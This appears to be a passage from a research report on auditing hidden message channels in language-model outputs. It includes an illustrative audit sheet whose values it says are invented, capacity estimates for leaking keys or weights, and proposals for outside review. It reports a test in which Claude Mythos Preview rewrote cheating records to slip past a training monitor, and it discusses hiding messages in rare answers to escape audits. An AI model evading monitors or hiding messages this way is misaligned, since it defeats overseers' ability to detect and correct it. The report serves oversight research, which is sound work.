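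In Anthropic's tests of its own training monitor, Claude Mythos Preview rewrote records of cheating to make them harder to detect. With one attempt per record, none of the rewritten cheats fell below the monitor's threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of five attempts each and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic does not train its models directly against its monitors or audits, and when an audit reveals a problem, the company builds a separate test to use while fixing it. An audit of hidden capacity would likewise need to keep the test that developers use separate from the one that produces the published figure.

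A sender could also escape a small audit by hiding messages in only one answer in a hundred. For now, this seems hard for a model to do without help. When Claude Mythos Preview had to take an action with 1% probability, using a source of randomness it devised itself, it typically decided that "no" was the likely outcome and never acted.

There is no agreed threshold for hidden capacity, and the Orange Book suggests that a single one would be arbitrary. But an auditor can still report how many bits the channel can carry, and each operator can compare that figure with the size of the secrets its own system holds.

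### An audit sheet

The sheet below shows what a routine report could look like for one version of a model. *All its values are invented.*

| Line | Result | What it requires | Outside auditor without the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and volume | 400 tokens per answer, 1 million answers a day | The service's traffic records | Length only, from test queries |
| Ceiling | 160 bits per answer, 20 megabytes a day | 10,000 answers and a reference model | Yes, for the auditor's own prompts |
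| Demonstrated capacity | 12 bits per answer, 1.5 megabytes a day | 400 planted messages and a receiver | Yes, by prompting |
| Leak of a chosen secret | Below detection; test detects 0.10 bits per answer | Control over the secret, and calibration | Only if the secret is in the prompt |
| Re-run with known seeds | Not done | Weights, seeds and complete logs | No |
| Ceiling for the raw reasoning | Not done | The full reasoning text | No, if users see only summaries |

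The ceiling on hidden capacity is the average surprisal of the answers under the reference model, here 0.4 bits per token. The demonstrated figure comes from a test in which the receiver fully recovered 332 of 400 random 16-bit messages. The lower 95% limit on the success rate is just under 80%, which corresponds to 12 bits per answer.

The channel is too small for a secret larger than the ceiling and large enough for one no larger than the demonstrated capacity. If the secret's size falls between these two figures, the sheet can't be used to tell whether the channel is large enough.

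| Secret | One answer | 1,000 answers | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, 1 bit | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Key, 128 bits | Undecided | Possible | Possible |
| Document, 800,000 bits | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Weights, 8 trillion bits | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Even at the ceiling, stealing the weights would take about 137 years, so an operator whose main concern is the weights could accept this model without a tighter bound, as long as the traffic stays like the sample. An operator with a key in the model's context should remove the key, because as few as 11 answers could leak it. A better estimator would change neither decision and would help only with the undecided case, where the operator could instead withhold unusually surprising answers or re-run the model.

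"Possible" means only that the channel has enough room. The 12 bits come from a model that the auditor asked to hide messages, so they are not evidence that the model hides anything in normal use. The fourth line tests for hiding in normal use, but only for one secret and for the kinds of channel used in its calibration.

This service would fail badly by the Orange Book's standards, because its daily ceiling, equivalent to about 1,850 bits per second, and its demonstrated capacity, about 139, are both in the "high" range. However, a customer who receives 100 answers a day gets only 0.014 bits per second at the demonstrated rate, far below the guideline's threshold for keeping records. That is still 1,200 bits a day, enough for nine 128-bit keys. An audit sheet should therefore give bits per answer and state the volume separately, so that readers can calculate the total for a particular receiver.

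The measurements also require very different amounts of computation. Scoring 10,000 answers means passing 4 million tokens through the reference model, or 1% of the service's daily output. The planted messages take only 160,000 tokens of output, plus the receiver's reading and any earlier trials to find a good method. Calibration with 100 runs at each of seven rates and 2,000 fresh answers per run would use 1.4 million answers, more than the service produces in a day. It makes sense to fill in the ceiling and the demonstrated figure for every version, and to repeat the calibration only when the estimator or the kind of output changes.

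Anyone can complete most of the sheet for an open-weight model, though only the operator of a service knows its traffic. For a closed model, an outside auditor can measure the ceiling and the demonstrated capacity through the public interface, but only on the auditor's own prompts, and the results may not hold for customers' prompts. The auditor also cannot fine-tune the sender unless the company offers fine-tuning.

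Some outside reviewers already see more than the public does. Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages of its pilot risk report to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) also received five redacted passages when it reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

A similar arrangement could cover the planted-message test without giving the auditor the weights. The auditor would supply random messages, the company would train and run the sender and receiver on its own machines, and the auditor would score the receiver's predictions. But the auditor would need proof that the receiver was given only the prompts and answers, since a company that wanted to exaggerate the risk could pass it the messages. Understating the risk would be easier, because the company could train the sender badly.
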